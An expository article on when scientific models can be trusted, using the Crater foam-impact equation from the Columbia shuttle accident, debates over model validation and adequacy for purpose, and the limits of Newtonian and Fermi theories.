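# When scientific models can be trusted: reliability within a tested domain and failure outside it

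## What a model is, and what it is to use one beyond its tests

A scientific model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, called its *target*, that people use to predict or explain how the target behaves. Models can be equations, computer programs, or physical things, such as a scale wing in a wind tunnel or a laboratory mouse that stands in for a human patient. Every model leaves something out, and most contain assumptions that their makers know to be false. Astronomers, for example, can treat each planet as a single point and still predict where it will be in the sky a century from now.

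A model proves accurate under particular conditions, and eventually people want to use it under others, such as for a longer bridge, a warmer climate, or an economy with a new central-bank policy. Past accuracy gives some reason to expect more of the same, but philosophers of science, engineers and forecasters still disagree about how much reason it gives and how far beyond the original conditions that reason extends. The terms of this debate are easiest to learn from an example, and the space shuttle provides an unusually well-documented one.

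On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a block of insulating foam from its external fuel tank struck the left wing. Two materials protected the wing from the heat of re-entry. Brittle silica tiles covered the underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, formed the leading edge. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so nobody knew which material the foam had hit or how much damage it had done. Over the following weekend, analysts at Boeing, one of NASA's contractors, estimated the damage with an equation called Crater.

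### The equation and its fitted constant

The equation, as it stands in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), is

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{\,0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{\,1/4}\;\rho_T^{\,1/6}}$$

- $p$ is the depth to which the projectile penetrates the tile, in inches.
- $L$ and $d$ are the projectile's length and diameter, in inches.
- $\rho_P$ and $\rho_T$ are the densities of projectile and tile, in pounds per cubic inch.
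- $S_T$ is the compressive strength of the tile, in pounds per square inch.
- $V$ is the part of the projectile's velocity at right angles to the tile, in inches per second. (The board's text has "at right angle to foam", evidently a slip.)
- $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break through the tile's glassy coating.

The predicted depth increases with the projectile's length, density and speed, and decreases with the tile's strength and density. Below the threshold velocity $V^*$ the coating holds and the predicted depth is zero. Only the component of velocity perpendicular to the surface counts, so a block that hits the wing at a shallow angle does far less damage than the same block hitting it head-on at the same speed.

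In their analysis slides, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) worked through an impact at 10 degrees. At that angle, foam traveling at 720 feet per second has a velocity of about 1,500 inches per second perpendicular to the tile. Subtracting their $V^*$ of 400 inches per second leaves 1,100. For a block 20 inches long and 6 inches across, the equation gives a depth of a little over three inches, and their slide lists 3.37.

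Apollo engineers wrote an earlier version of the equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids, the specks of rock that hit spacecraft at very high speed, and their successors adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. The constant 0.0195 makes the equation fit depths measured in experiments and does not come from a physical principle. Setting a model's adjustable numbers so that its output fits known data is called *calibration*.

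This is one difference between a model and a law or theory. A law states a regularity that scientists believe holds in every case of a given kind. For example, the total momentum of two colliding bodies stays the same, whatever they are made of. A theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, is a connected body of principles that explains such regularities and lets scientists derive new ones. A model represents something more particular, here foam hitting a tile, and its makers may borrow laws, add simplifying assumptions and fill the gaps with fitted numbers. Scientists use these terms loosely (the Standard Model of particle physics is a theory by these definitions), but the distinction matters when a prediction fails, since the Columbia accident, for example, gave nobody a reason to doubt the conservation of momentum.

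NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which the agency first developed partly with the Columbia findings in mind, uses the word "abstraction" for the simplifying, focusing or transforming that turns a real system into a model. Crater's abstraction is severe. It reduces a ragged block to a length and a diameter and treats a tile as uniform, although the bottom layer of a real tile is denser and much stronger than the rest.

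### The flight beside the tests

The conditions under which people have compared a model's predictions with observation make up its *tested range*. Crater's was narrow. Experimenters had dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired sprayed-on foam at them in 1979 and 1999, with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches and, by the board's account, at single tiles instead of the close-fitting groups on the shuttle. They tried nothing bigger because nobody believed that anything bigger could hit the vehicle. The board set the test conditions, and the limits within which engineers considered the equation applicable, beside the values for Columbia:

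| Quantity | Tests or stated limits | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Largest block | 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches |
| Diameter $d$ | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Ratio $L/d$ | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Projectile density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Velocity | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |
| Tile | standard light tile | standard and a denser type |

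Using a model for conditions outside its tested range is *extrapolation*. By volume, this use was an extrapolation by a factor of 400, or 640 on the larger estimate of 1,920 cubic inches that Parker and colleagues used for the tiles. But the equation does not include volume. It has four stated limits, and density, velocity and the ratio of length to diameter were all well within theirs. Only the diameter was outside its limit. Whether a use counts as extrapolation can therefore depend on which quantities someone thought to write down.

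The analysis went beyond the tests both in the equation and in the value entered for the threshold $V^*$. According to Parker and colleagues, tests had put $V^*$ at 6,500 inches per second for a projectile of 0.11 cubic inches, 4,500 for 0.33, 3,200 for 1 and 2,500 for 3. For the flight block, at 1,920 cubic inches, they entered a guess of 400. Doubling that guess to 800 lowers the predicted depth from 3.37 inches to 2.49.

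### "Conservative"

Parker and colleagues tabulated predictions for nine combinations of impact point and tile type, and in six of them the hole was deeper than the tile was thick. In the worst case, the foam was predicted to go 4.7 inches into a tile less than 3 inches thick. Taken at face value, these results meant that aluminum under the wing would be exposed during re-entry.

The engineers had two reasons to expect less damage than Crater calculated. They expected the dense bottom layer, which the equation ignores, to stop the foam. They also knew that in tests Crater had predicted deeper holes than the foam made, so they considered it "conservative", meaning that it errs on the safe side. On the slide where they argued this, they also wrote "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database".

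But the claim that Crater overpredicts is also a generalization from tests on projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. An equation that overpredicts for small projectiles may underpredict for large ones. The engineers were unsure how large the error was but assumed they knew its direction, and the small-foam data could not establish either for a block of 1,200 cubic inches.

A later comparison shows how accurate the formula was within its tested domain. In *Foam-on-Tile Impact Modeling for the STS-107 Investigation*, Stellingwerf, Robinson and colleagues checked the formula they believed the Columbia analysts had used against ten of the foam shots from 1999. Its constant came from older experiments at Texas A&M University, so this was an *out-of-sample test*, a comparison of a model's predictions with data not used to build or calibrate it. The formula predicted too deep a hole in eight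 shots and correctly predicted no hole in one. In the remaining shot, a one-inch cube fired at 1,788 feet per second and a shallow 10 degrees, it predicted no damage, but the foam left a hole a tenth of an inch deep. Leaving out one shot they considered anomalous, they put the average error at 0.95 centimeters, about a fifth of a tile's thickness. When they refitted the formula to the 1999 data, the constant fell from 0.0195 to 0.0086 and the exponent of 0.45 rose to 0.67.

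So the engineers were mostly right about small foam, but they had only one full-size case. In 1992, on the flight called STS-50, a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia and left a gouge half an inch deep. Using their estimate of the conditions on that flight, Parker and colleagues got 0.53 inches from the equation. This looks like a success, though a fragile one, since an impact angle two degrees steeper would have tripled the calculated depth. And if they had picked the threshold of 400 to match that flight, the agreement was calibration and did not test the equation. Either way, this case did not support the idea that the true depth would be much less than the calculated one.

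### From ice on carbon to foam on carbon

Crater dealt only with tiles, so for the leading edge the analysts used a similar equation. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at carbon-carbon to help designers choose how thick to make the panels. Nobody had data on foam striking a panel.

At 720 feet per second, the ice equation gave a penetration depth of 0.18 inches for an impact at 10 degrees, 0.23 at 15, 0.28 at 20 and 0.33 at 25. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so the equation predicted a hole at angles much above 15 degrees. One of the foam's possible paths ended on the leading edge at 21 degrees. The calculation again predicted penetration, and the engineers again overrode it. They reasoned that because foam is softer and less dense than ice, a panel that could survive ice at 15 degrees could survive foam at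 21.

The adjustment for softness was sensible, but they made no matching adjustment for size. A block of 1,200 cubic inches at 2.4 pounds per cubic foot weighs 1.67 pounds, about twenty times as much as the ice cylinder. The board called the step a "qualitative extrapolation" and noted that some engineers were uncomfortable with it, but nobody analyzed the panels further. The slides listed lost coating as the likely damage to the panels, and the overall conclusion was that Columbia could return safely, provided that a thermal analysis still under way showed no problem.

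On February 1 hot gas entered the left wing through a breach in the leading edge, and Columbia broke up over the southern United States. All seven astronauts died. That July investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel that had flown on the shuttle Atlantis, and the foam left a hole 16 by 17 inches. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, a compilation of the board's conclusions, includes this result and the finding that foam had critically damaged the leading edge of Columbia's wing.

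### Where the tests ran out

A model's *domain of validity* is all the conditions under which it is accurate enough for a stated purpose, whether or not anybody has tested them. It depends on the model and the world, while the tested range depends on which tests people have run. The purpose matters because an equation that is too crude for judging a damaged wing may be good enough for screening small pieces of ice before a launch. The domain can be much wider than the tested range, and there may be no way to tell whether it includes an untested use. The board made this point about Crater when it wrote that outside the validated limits "Crater's precision is unknown".

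The physics helps explain why a domain has an edge. Within a *regime*, a set of conditions under which the same causes dominate and the same relations hold, a formula fitted to some cases has a fair chance of covering the others. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute in Texas found two regimes for foam hitting tile. The tile holds if the pressure on it stays below about 50 pounds per square inch, and crushes above that. In Walker's simulations, a one-inch foam cube at 700 feet per second did no damage at 15 degrees and dug a crater at 23. The wing's leading edge had no such simple rule, because the outcome depended on both the pressure and the area over which the foam pressed, and either the face of a panel or its supporting rib could give way. A small cylinder of ice loads a small patch, so tests with ice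 may never have produced the kind of failure that a large block of foam can cause.

The tests supported the model's predictions about small projectiles hitting single tiles. Because the formula made rough physical sense, they also gave weaker support to some predictions about larger projectiles. Foam had not brought down any of the 112 earlier flights, which gave managers a separate reason for confidence. People well beyond engineering dispute how much a run of successes of either kind can prove.

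It is also unclear how the engineers could have found the edge of the domain in time. The equation returns a depth for any input, so its output would not have revealed the edge. The engineers had read the test records, which showed where the data ended, but they needed larger tests or a different kind of model to learn whether the physics changed beyond that point. More general impact codes existed in January 2003, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because of the time needed to check their results against tests.

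Columbia has become a *counterexample*, a case in which a model's prediction fails and which critics offer as evidence against the model or against some use of it. The board found both that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for judging damage from debris and that the team had used Crater well outside its test database. But it is not obvious that Crater's critics are right about the tiles. In 2003 investigators fired five large foam blocks at a panel of tiles from a landing-gear door, at planned angles of 5 to 13 degrees, and Stellingwerf and colleagues describe the damage in all five tests as very slight. Crater had predicted several inches. The engineers' hunch that it was overpredicting may have been correct there, though the foam was about 20 percent less dense than specified, so the tests probably understated the danger. For the leading edge, the calculation based on ice predicted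 a hole, and the foam did make one. The engineers had corrected that result, and their corrected prediction was the one that failed.

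## What it means to call a model valid

The Columbia board faulted the analysts for using Crater outside the range in which engineers had validated it, but "valid" has several meanings, and a model can be valid in one sense and not in another. Some people who call a model valid mean that it is true. Engineers usually mean that its errors stay below a stated size under stated conditions. The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks the useful question is whether particular people can do a particular job with the model.

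### Validity as truth

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They were writing about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which scientists were using to judge, for instance, whether nuclear waste could be stored safely under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The International Atomic Energy Agency had defined a validated model as one that provides "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". That comes close to saying that a validated model is true, and Oreskes and colleagues argue that no test can show a model to be true.

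Their argument begins with closed systems, whose descriptions include everything that could affect the outcome. Arithmetic is closed because mathematicians fix the meaning of every symbol, but everyday statements are open. Suppose a colleague tells you that if it rains tomorrow she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but when you go to her house she is out, because her mother has died. She meant what she said, but her statement did not account for that possibility.

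Groundwater models are open in the same way. A modeler needs to know how easily water moves through the rock everywhere in a region, but has measurements only from scattered points, taken at a scale much smaller than the blocks into which the model divides the ground. Drilling enough holes to fill the gaps could itself change how the water flows. Oreskes later added, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, that modelers may also have framed the problem wrongly or chosen equations that fit the real processes badly.

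Different models can give the same output. In a simplified model of the ground between two rivers, the height of the water table depends on the ratio of the rate at which rain soaks in to the ease with which the rock lets water through. If a modeler doubles both, the calculated water levels stay the same, but the water and any waste dissolved in it move twice as fast. Someone who checks only the water levels cannot tell the two versions apart.

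A match between a model and the data does not prove that the model is right. A correct model would match the data, but other models would too, and in an open system nobody can rule them all out. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that a model is right because it matches the data *affirming the consequent*. Suppose a colleague says she will stay home and work on her paper if it rains. Finding her at home with the paper does not prove that it is raining, because she may have decided to work through a fine day.

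This reasoning applies to much more than models. No set of observations strictly proves that aspirin relieves headaches, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that no scientific hypothesis can be verified. The argument therefore gives no special reason to distrust models. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, complained that people who call validation impossible equate it with certainty instead of a degree of belief. Oreskes and colleagues prefer the word "confirmation", but Rykiel's dictionary listed confirm, corroborate, validate and verify as synonyms.

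The objection succeeds against the logical argument, but Oreskes and colleagues also had evidence that the objection doesn't affect. Hydrologists had checked the predictions of groundwater models years after the models were calibrated. A review of five such studies found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases the modelers had calibrated on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five cases are not many, but the models could have predicted accurately, and the logical argument would have been the same if they had.

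Oreskes and colleagues also criticized the usual test, in which modelers calibrate on half the data and then "verify" on the other half. Typically the second comparison goes badly and the modelers adjust the model again, so the second half of the data is also used for calibration.

They do allow that a match can support a hypothesis without proving it, and probability theory shows how. If a hypothesis $H$ implies an observation $E$, Bayes's theorem reduces to

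$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation and $P(E)$ is the probability of the observation whether or not the hypothesis is true. Say that the chance of rain is 30 percent, and that your colleague stays home on every wet day and half of dry ones. The probability of finding her at home is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. Finding her there raises the probability of rain from 30 percent to 0.3/0.65, about 46 percent.

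This calculation cannot confirm a whole model, though. Wendy Parker (2020; not the Parker of the Columbia slides) points out in *Model Evaluation* that scientists usually know from the outset that a model contains false assumptions. If $H$ is the claim that the model is true in every detail, $P(H)$ is then zero and no observation can raise it. She also worries that people who think a good match has confirmed "the model" will trust its other results, including ones that the false assumptions spoil.

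### "All models are wrong"

Statisticians sum this up with George Box's slogan, "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced its origin in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). The first half appeared in a 1976 article, where Box wrote twice that all models are wrong. He concluded that scientists should look for economical descriptions, since elaborating a model will not make it correct, and should watch for what is "importantly wrong". The full sentence was a section heading in a talk he gave in April 1978 and published the next year.

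Box (1979) used the ideal gas law as an example in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. The law is $PV = nRT$, where $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ temperature and $R$ a constant. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

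Some statisticians dislike Box's slogan. Mark van der Laan called it "complete nonsense" because people cite it to excuse models whose assumptions they know to be unrealistic (Amstat News, 2015). His example was a spacecraft, where simplifying assumptions would kill the astronauts. People surely do misuse the remark, but Box's own warning about important errors already covers this complaint. Columbia is also an awkward case for van der Laan, because a crude calculation predicted a hole in the shuttle's wing and the engineers overrode it.

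George Box's slogan that all models are wrong but some are useful does not specify what a model is useful for, or how wrong is too wrong. Box returned to the second question in a 1987 textbook with Norman Draper. According to the quotation site Today in Science History, they wrote on page 74 that the practical question is "how wrong do they have to be to not be ...".

### Measured error within a stated range

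Engineers answer Box's question by setting a tolerance. For Rykiel, who wrote about ecological models but took his definitions partly from engineering, to validate a model is to show that it "meets some specified performance standard under specified conditions". A simple standard would be

$$|m(x) - y(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every tested condition } x \text{ in the range } R$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's prediction, $y(x)$ is the measured value and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error. This claim is modest, and people can check it. It does not imply that the model gets the causes right. Rykiel cites the ecologist Hal Caswell, who argued in 1976 that scientists could validate a model as a predictor and refute it as a theory.

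Engineers distinguish validation from *verification*, which means checking only whether a program solves its equations correctly. For example, a program might calculate how far a dropped object falls by moving forward in small steps of time, holding the speed constant during each step. Ignoring air, the exact answer after two seconds is 19.6 meters. The program gives 14.7 meters with steps of half a second and 19.5 meters with steps of a hundredth of a second. Comparing these results with the exact answer is verification, and it requires no measurements of real falling objects.

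Validating a program that calculates how far objects fall means dropping something and comparing the result with the calculation. A steel ball will fall about as far as the program calculates, but a feather will not, even though the program solves its equation equally well for both. A good match with data also does not show that the code is right, because a fitted constant can compensate for a programming mistake.

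The terminology is confusing because some hydrologists use "verification" for the second half of a split-data test, which is closer to what engineers call validation. Oreskes and colleagues object to using "verification" even for the comparison with an exact solution, which they would call bench-marking. They object because people write numerical programs mostly for problems that have no exact solution to compare with.

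A validation in the engineers' sense holds only for the conditions tested. If those conditions change, Rykiel says, the modeler has to validate the model again, a step he calls *qualification*. If the model passes, people may use it more widely. If it fails, they should keep to the old range, where the earlier result still holds.

The dispute over models of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site, was partly about whether a model's failure outside its intended use matters. One group of scientists there argued that testing a model in areas irrelevant to the regulations wasted resources and could lead people to reject a model that was adequate for the task. Oreskes and colleagues answered that a failure in one setting can cast doubt on how the model represents the processes in every setting. Which side is right seems to depend on how well the tests cover the intended use. If engineers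 have tested a pump model at every speed the pump will run at, it matters little that the model fails at higher speeds. But nobody can test a model of a waste site over thousands of years, so its users rely on it to represent the processes correctly, and a failure in any setting is relevant.

Someone also has to choose the tolerance. Rykiel's main complaint about his own field was that ecologists announced they had validated models without naming a criterion. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had suggested that when the data are too uncertain for any model to meet a criterion, people should replace the criterion with a more plausible one that is still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable.

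### Adequacy for purpose

In Wendy Parker's view, that depends on what the model is for. *Adequacy for purpose* is a model's being good enough for a particular job, done by particular users in particular circumstances. The idea is older than her paper. In 2007 a US National Research Council report described model evaluation as deciding whether and when a model suits its intended purpose, and Rykiel's account also mentions intended use. She noticed that its advocates had said little about what adequacy is, and offered two definitions:

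- A model is adequate for a purpose in an *instance* of use if using it on that occasion results in the achievement of the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a purpose in a *type* of use if, whenever people use it in that way, they are very likely to achieve the purpose.

A type of use combines a kind of user, a method and a range of circumstances. The probability that counts as "very likely" can depend on how important it is to succeed.

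A model can be adequate in an instance by luck, as a stopped clock is when someone happens to look at it at the right minute. In Wendy Parker's example, a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases have caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they have. The model is adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. Adequacy in a type of use is hard to get by luck, because a model that works nearly every time, over many occasions, presumably has features that make it work. This second kind of adequacy depends on what would happen if the model were used, so a model can be adequate for an emergency that never occurs.

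She illustrates the second definition with a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. The model's purpose is to predict whether water at certain places on the US coast will exceed a set hazardous level during a 48-hour forecast period. Its users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a fixed method in their usual circumstances, with the power on and a climate like today's. The model is adequate for this type of use if the forecasters are very likely to get the yes-or-no answer right.

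Whether a model is adequate for a purpose depends on the conditions in which it is used as well as on the size of its error. Suppose a storm surge is hazardous at 3 meters and the model is never off by more than half a meter. If the surge is going to be 5 meters, the forecast will be at least 4.5 and forecasters will issue a warning. If the surge is going to be 3.2 meters, the forecast may be 2.7, so they would not issue one. The forecasters can therefore be wrong about whether to warn only when the surge is within half a meter of 3 meters. On a coast where one storm in fifty comes that close, they will be right at least 98 percent of the time. On a coast where one in three does, they could be wrong a third of the time. The same model may be adequate on the first coast and inadequate on the second.

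Changing any other part of the arrangement can have a similar effect. The model is no use to a town that wants to know, to within 10 centimeters, how high to build a wall. Forecasters who start with less information about the storm may make worse predictions with the same model. A warmer climate with higher seas could move more storms into the range where half a meter matters. Wendy Parker's main point about what makes a model adequate is that the model, target, user, method, circumstances and goal have to fit together. A very accurate set of equations can fail to explain anything to users who cannot follow them, and a delicate physical model can fail in a room that vibrates.

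People have objected that this way of judging models blames them for other people's failings. If a nearly perfect model gives bad results because its user is careless, it seems odd to call the model inadequate. Wendy Parker replies that the verdict covers only that use, and that the model may be adequate for many others. Builders judge I-beams and hammers in the same way. Parker distinguishes adequacy in practice, with the users and methods that scientists actually have, from adequacy in principle, with ideal ones. The verdict also doesn't settle what to fix, which could be the method or the user's training.

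Another worry is that the account treats accuracy as just one useful feature among others, even though faster computers will eventually let scientists build models accurate enough for almost any purpose. Wendy Parker agrees that highly accurate models are often desirable but doubts they will always be the best tool, because their users will still have limited cognitive abilities.

Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which each process that modelers add makes a model more realistic but harder to test. She cites a 1973 study of how radioactive substances move through ecosystems, in which adding variables reduced the bias in the results but increased their uncertainty, because measurement errors accumulated. Morrison, Harvard and colleagues similarly argue that more complexity and finer resolution do not guarantee that a climate model will be more adequate for its purpose. Bhakthavatsalam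 and Cartwright (2017) go further and argue that for many purposes a theory need not fit the observations closely.

### Testing for adequacy

The direct way to test a model's adequacy is to use it for its intended job and check the results. If the job is to predict the output of a group of wind turbines to a given accuracy, an evaluator can sample the model's predictions and count how many were accurate enough. The result depends on the sample, since a run of calm weeks might be unusually easy to predict. To test a single prediction, such as one of tomorrow's output, the evaluator can compare it with the actual output a day later.

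Often a direct test is impossible or unacceptable. Testing a model of a reactor leak directly would require a real leak. Climate scientists model several scenarios of future emissions, at most one of which will happen. An evaluator can then test the model indirectly, by looking at how it performs in other uses. For the reactor model, that might mean checking how well it reproduces the spread of some other material at another site. If that site is flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result gives only weak support, and it can be very hard to work out how weak.

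Evaluators can also examine a model's structure without running it. For example, a climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab cannot predict how ocean currents will change. They can also test the model's parts separately, although a large error in one part may not matter if another part reliably offsets it.

Wendy Parker describes a case that combined several of these methods. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked that its water levels for past years fell on the correct side of the thresholds where damage begins, and that changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by plausible amounts. They also counted the model's speed in its favor, because they had five years to compare many policies. They judged the model adequate after several favorable results, but did not explain why those results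 were enough. Parker has no rule for this either, and says that working one out is a task for philosophers of evidence.

The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded from difficulties like these that the standard is too demanding. He argued in 2014 that evaluators often cannot tell whether a climate model will predict long-term change to within a given margin, so they should ask whether its results are "real possibilities", which are roughly outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Wendy Parker replied that showing what is possible is itself a purpose, and that it is easier to judge a model against this purpose.

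This works as a defense of her definition, but it is less useful to a city engineer who has to choose the height of a sea wall, because a list of possible sea levels is not a forecast. The engineer lacks a forecast because of what scientists do not know, and a different definition of validity would not change that.

### When makers and users are different people

Bokulich and Wendy Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the account from models of the world to *data models*, which are processed versions of raw measurements. One example is a table of the bacteria in a gut sample, which software works out from fragments of DNA. Bokulich and Parker hold that people should judge data, too, by adequacy for particular purposes.

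Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that when one group generates data and another uses them, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data models. She proposes separating three meanings of "data model". Her example comes from software for studying communities of microbes. Laboratories put the tables this software produces into public databases, and someone may download one years later to answer a question that nobody had thought of when the laboratory made it. The laboratory cannot check the table against a purpose it does not know, and the later user may not know which fragments the software discarded.

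Wendy Parker's paper offers part of an answer by allowing evaluators to ask for what range of purposes a model is adequate. The makers could publish how they processed the samples and which uses they have tested, and leave the rest of the judgment to the users. This keeps her definition intact, but neither group can make the whole evaluation alone, and the makers have to rely on something like the engineers' stated error and range. The same can happen with models of the world, as it did with Crater, whose makers could not have tested it for a use that nobody foresaw.

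## Where a model's domain of validity ends

Sometimes people can calculate where a model will stop being accurate enough, because a better theory or the model's own mathematics gives the size of the error. For example, it now takes only a few lines to calculate where Newton's formula for the energy of a moving body stops being accurate enough. More often, people know only where the tests stopped. Crater's stated limits, for instance, recorded little more than what engineers had fired at tiles.

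### An error that people can calculate

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has a kinetic energy of $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, gives a different formula, in which $c$ is the speed of light:

$$K = mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}} - 1\right)$$

The two look unrelated until one expands Einstein's formula in powers of $v/c$:

$$K = \tfrac12 mv^2\left(1 + \frac34\,\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \frac58\,\frac{v^4}{c^4} + \cdots\right)$$

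Newton's formula for kinetic energy is the first term in the expansion of the relativistic formula in powers of $v/c$. The next term shows that, at low speeds, Newton's formula underestimates the relativistic value by a fraction of about $\frac{3}{4}(v/c)^2$.

| Speed | Shortfall estimated from the leading correction | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 km per second (low Earth orbit) | 0.00000005% | 0.00000005% |
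| one tenth of light speed | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| half of light speed | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| nine tenths of light speed | 60.8% | 68.7% |

The estimate is still close at half the speed of light, but it is too low at nine tenths because the omitted terms are no longer small.

This gives a boundary once we choose the largest acceptable error. If that error is $\varepsilon$, as a fraction, Newton's formula is good enough up to a speed of about $c\sqrt{4\varepsilon/3}$. For an error of one percent, that is 11.5 percent of light speed, or about 35,000 kilometers a second, far faster than any spacecraft has traveled.

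Newton could not have done this calculation, because his formula does not contain $c$ or any other speed with which to compare $v$. It gives an energy even for a body moving at twice the speed of light. Before relativity, physicists knew only the speeds at which they had tested the formula. The physicist Byron Jennings uses classical mechanics as his main example of this in *On the Nature of Science* (2008). He writes that a vast number of observations had confirmed it but did not prove it correct everywhere.

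Even with Einstein's formula, the calculation covers only the error due to high speed, so a small value of $v/c$ does not rule out errors from other causes. An electron in a hydrogen atom moves at roughly 1/137 of the speed of light, where the leading correction is 0.004 percent. Classical physics still fails to describe the atom, because it implies that the electron will spiral into the nucleus almost at once. Physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain why it does not. Gravity sets another limit, which astronomers encountered in the orbit of Mercury.

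### Theories that estimate their own error

Physicists have learned to build some theories whose errors they can estimate before a successor theory exists. An *effective theory* describes nature only up to some energy, or equivalently down to some distance. The philosopher Sébastien Rivat argues in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations* (2020) that such theories occur across physics and are distinctive because they "contain intrinsic empirical limitations".

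The method is to write each predicted quantity as a series:

$$A = A_0\left[1 + a_1\frac{E}{\Lambda} + a_2\left(\frac{E}{\Lambda}\right)^2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $E$ is the energy of the process, $\Lambda$ is the energy at which physicists expect the theory to fail, and the coefficients $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on are plain numbers. If $E$ is a tenth of $\Lambda$ and the first correction is the squared term, omitting that term causes an error of about one percent, provided $a_2$ is near one. Users can therefore estimate the error without knowing the better theory. Newton's formula fits the same pattern in hindsight, since at low speeds $(v/c)^2$ is twice the ratio of the kinetic energy to $mc^2$.

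Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force is the standard example. Fermi proposed it in 1934 to explain beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. He assumed that the four particles interact at a single point. The strength of this interaction is given by the Fermi constant, $G_F$, which is about $1.17 \times 10^{-5}$ GeV$^{-2}$. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.

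The unit of $G_F$ matters here. Because the constant comes in inverse energy squared, a pure number such as a probability has to depend on $G_F$ multiplied by the square of an energy, so the weak force has larger effects at higher energies. When a neutrino hits an electron, the *cross-section*, which is the effective size of the target, is $G_F^2 s/\pi$, where $s$ is the square of the total collision energy. But the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to one, and this caps the cross-section at $16\pi/s$ for a collision at a point. The cap falls as the energy rises. The theory stays within it only if

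$$\frac{G_F^2\, s}{\pi} \le \frac{16\pi}{s}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{s}}{2} \le \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{G_F}} \approx 500\ \text{GeV}$$

Fermi's theory must fail by the energy above which it gives impossible probabilities. The lecture notes *Neutrino Physics* put this threshold at 500 GeV for half of the collision energy. A thesis, *Lepton Flavor Violating Radion Decays in the Randall-Sundrum Scenario* (2008), puts it at a momentum of 300 GeV, and *The Quantum Gravity Scale and the Swampland* (2024) also gets about 300 GeV by taking $1/\sqrt{G_F}$. The differences come from conventions and from how strictly one applies the limit on probability, so the argument can only place the threshold at a few hundred GeV.

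### Why the real limit can come sooner

Fermi's theory in fact gives way well below 300 GeV. The weak force acts through a particle, the W boson, which physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva discovered in 1983 and which has a mass of about 80 GeV. If $g$ is the strength with which the W couples to other particles, $M_W$ its mass and $q$ the energy it carries across, the strength of the force is proportional to

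$$\frac{g^2}{M_W^2 - q^2} = \frac{g^2}{M_W^2}\left(1 + \frac{q^2}{M_W^2} + \cdots\right)$$

The first term is Fermi's theory. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, $q$ is at most about 0.1 GeV and the correction is around two parts in a million. For the decay of B mesons, which are about five times as heavy as a proton, the correction is still less than half a percent. Physicists still use Fermi's theory for such decays, as the lecture notes *Field Theory and Standard Model* explain. When $q$ approaches 80 GeV, each term in the series is about as large as the one before, and the approximation is useless. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) shows that with the W included, the neutrino cross-section levels off instead of climbing.

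So the figure of a few hundred GeV was an upper limit. Low-energy experiments could not have determined the energy at which Fermi's theory actually fails, because $G_F$ depends only on the ratio of $g$ to $M_W$. The measured $G_F$ makes $M_W$ about 123 GeV times $g$. *The Standard Model of Electroweak Interactions* argues from this that if $g$ is less than one, the W must be lighter than 123 GeV. The actual value of $g$ is about 0.65. If it had been ten times smaller, a W of 8 GeV would have produced the same $G_F$, and muon decay would have differed from Fermi's prediction by only about 0.02 percent. The theory would then have broken down at a tenth of the energy at which it did.

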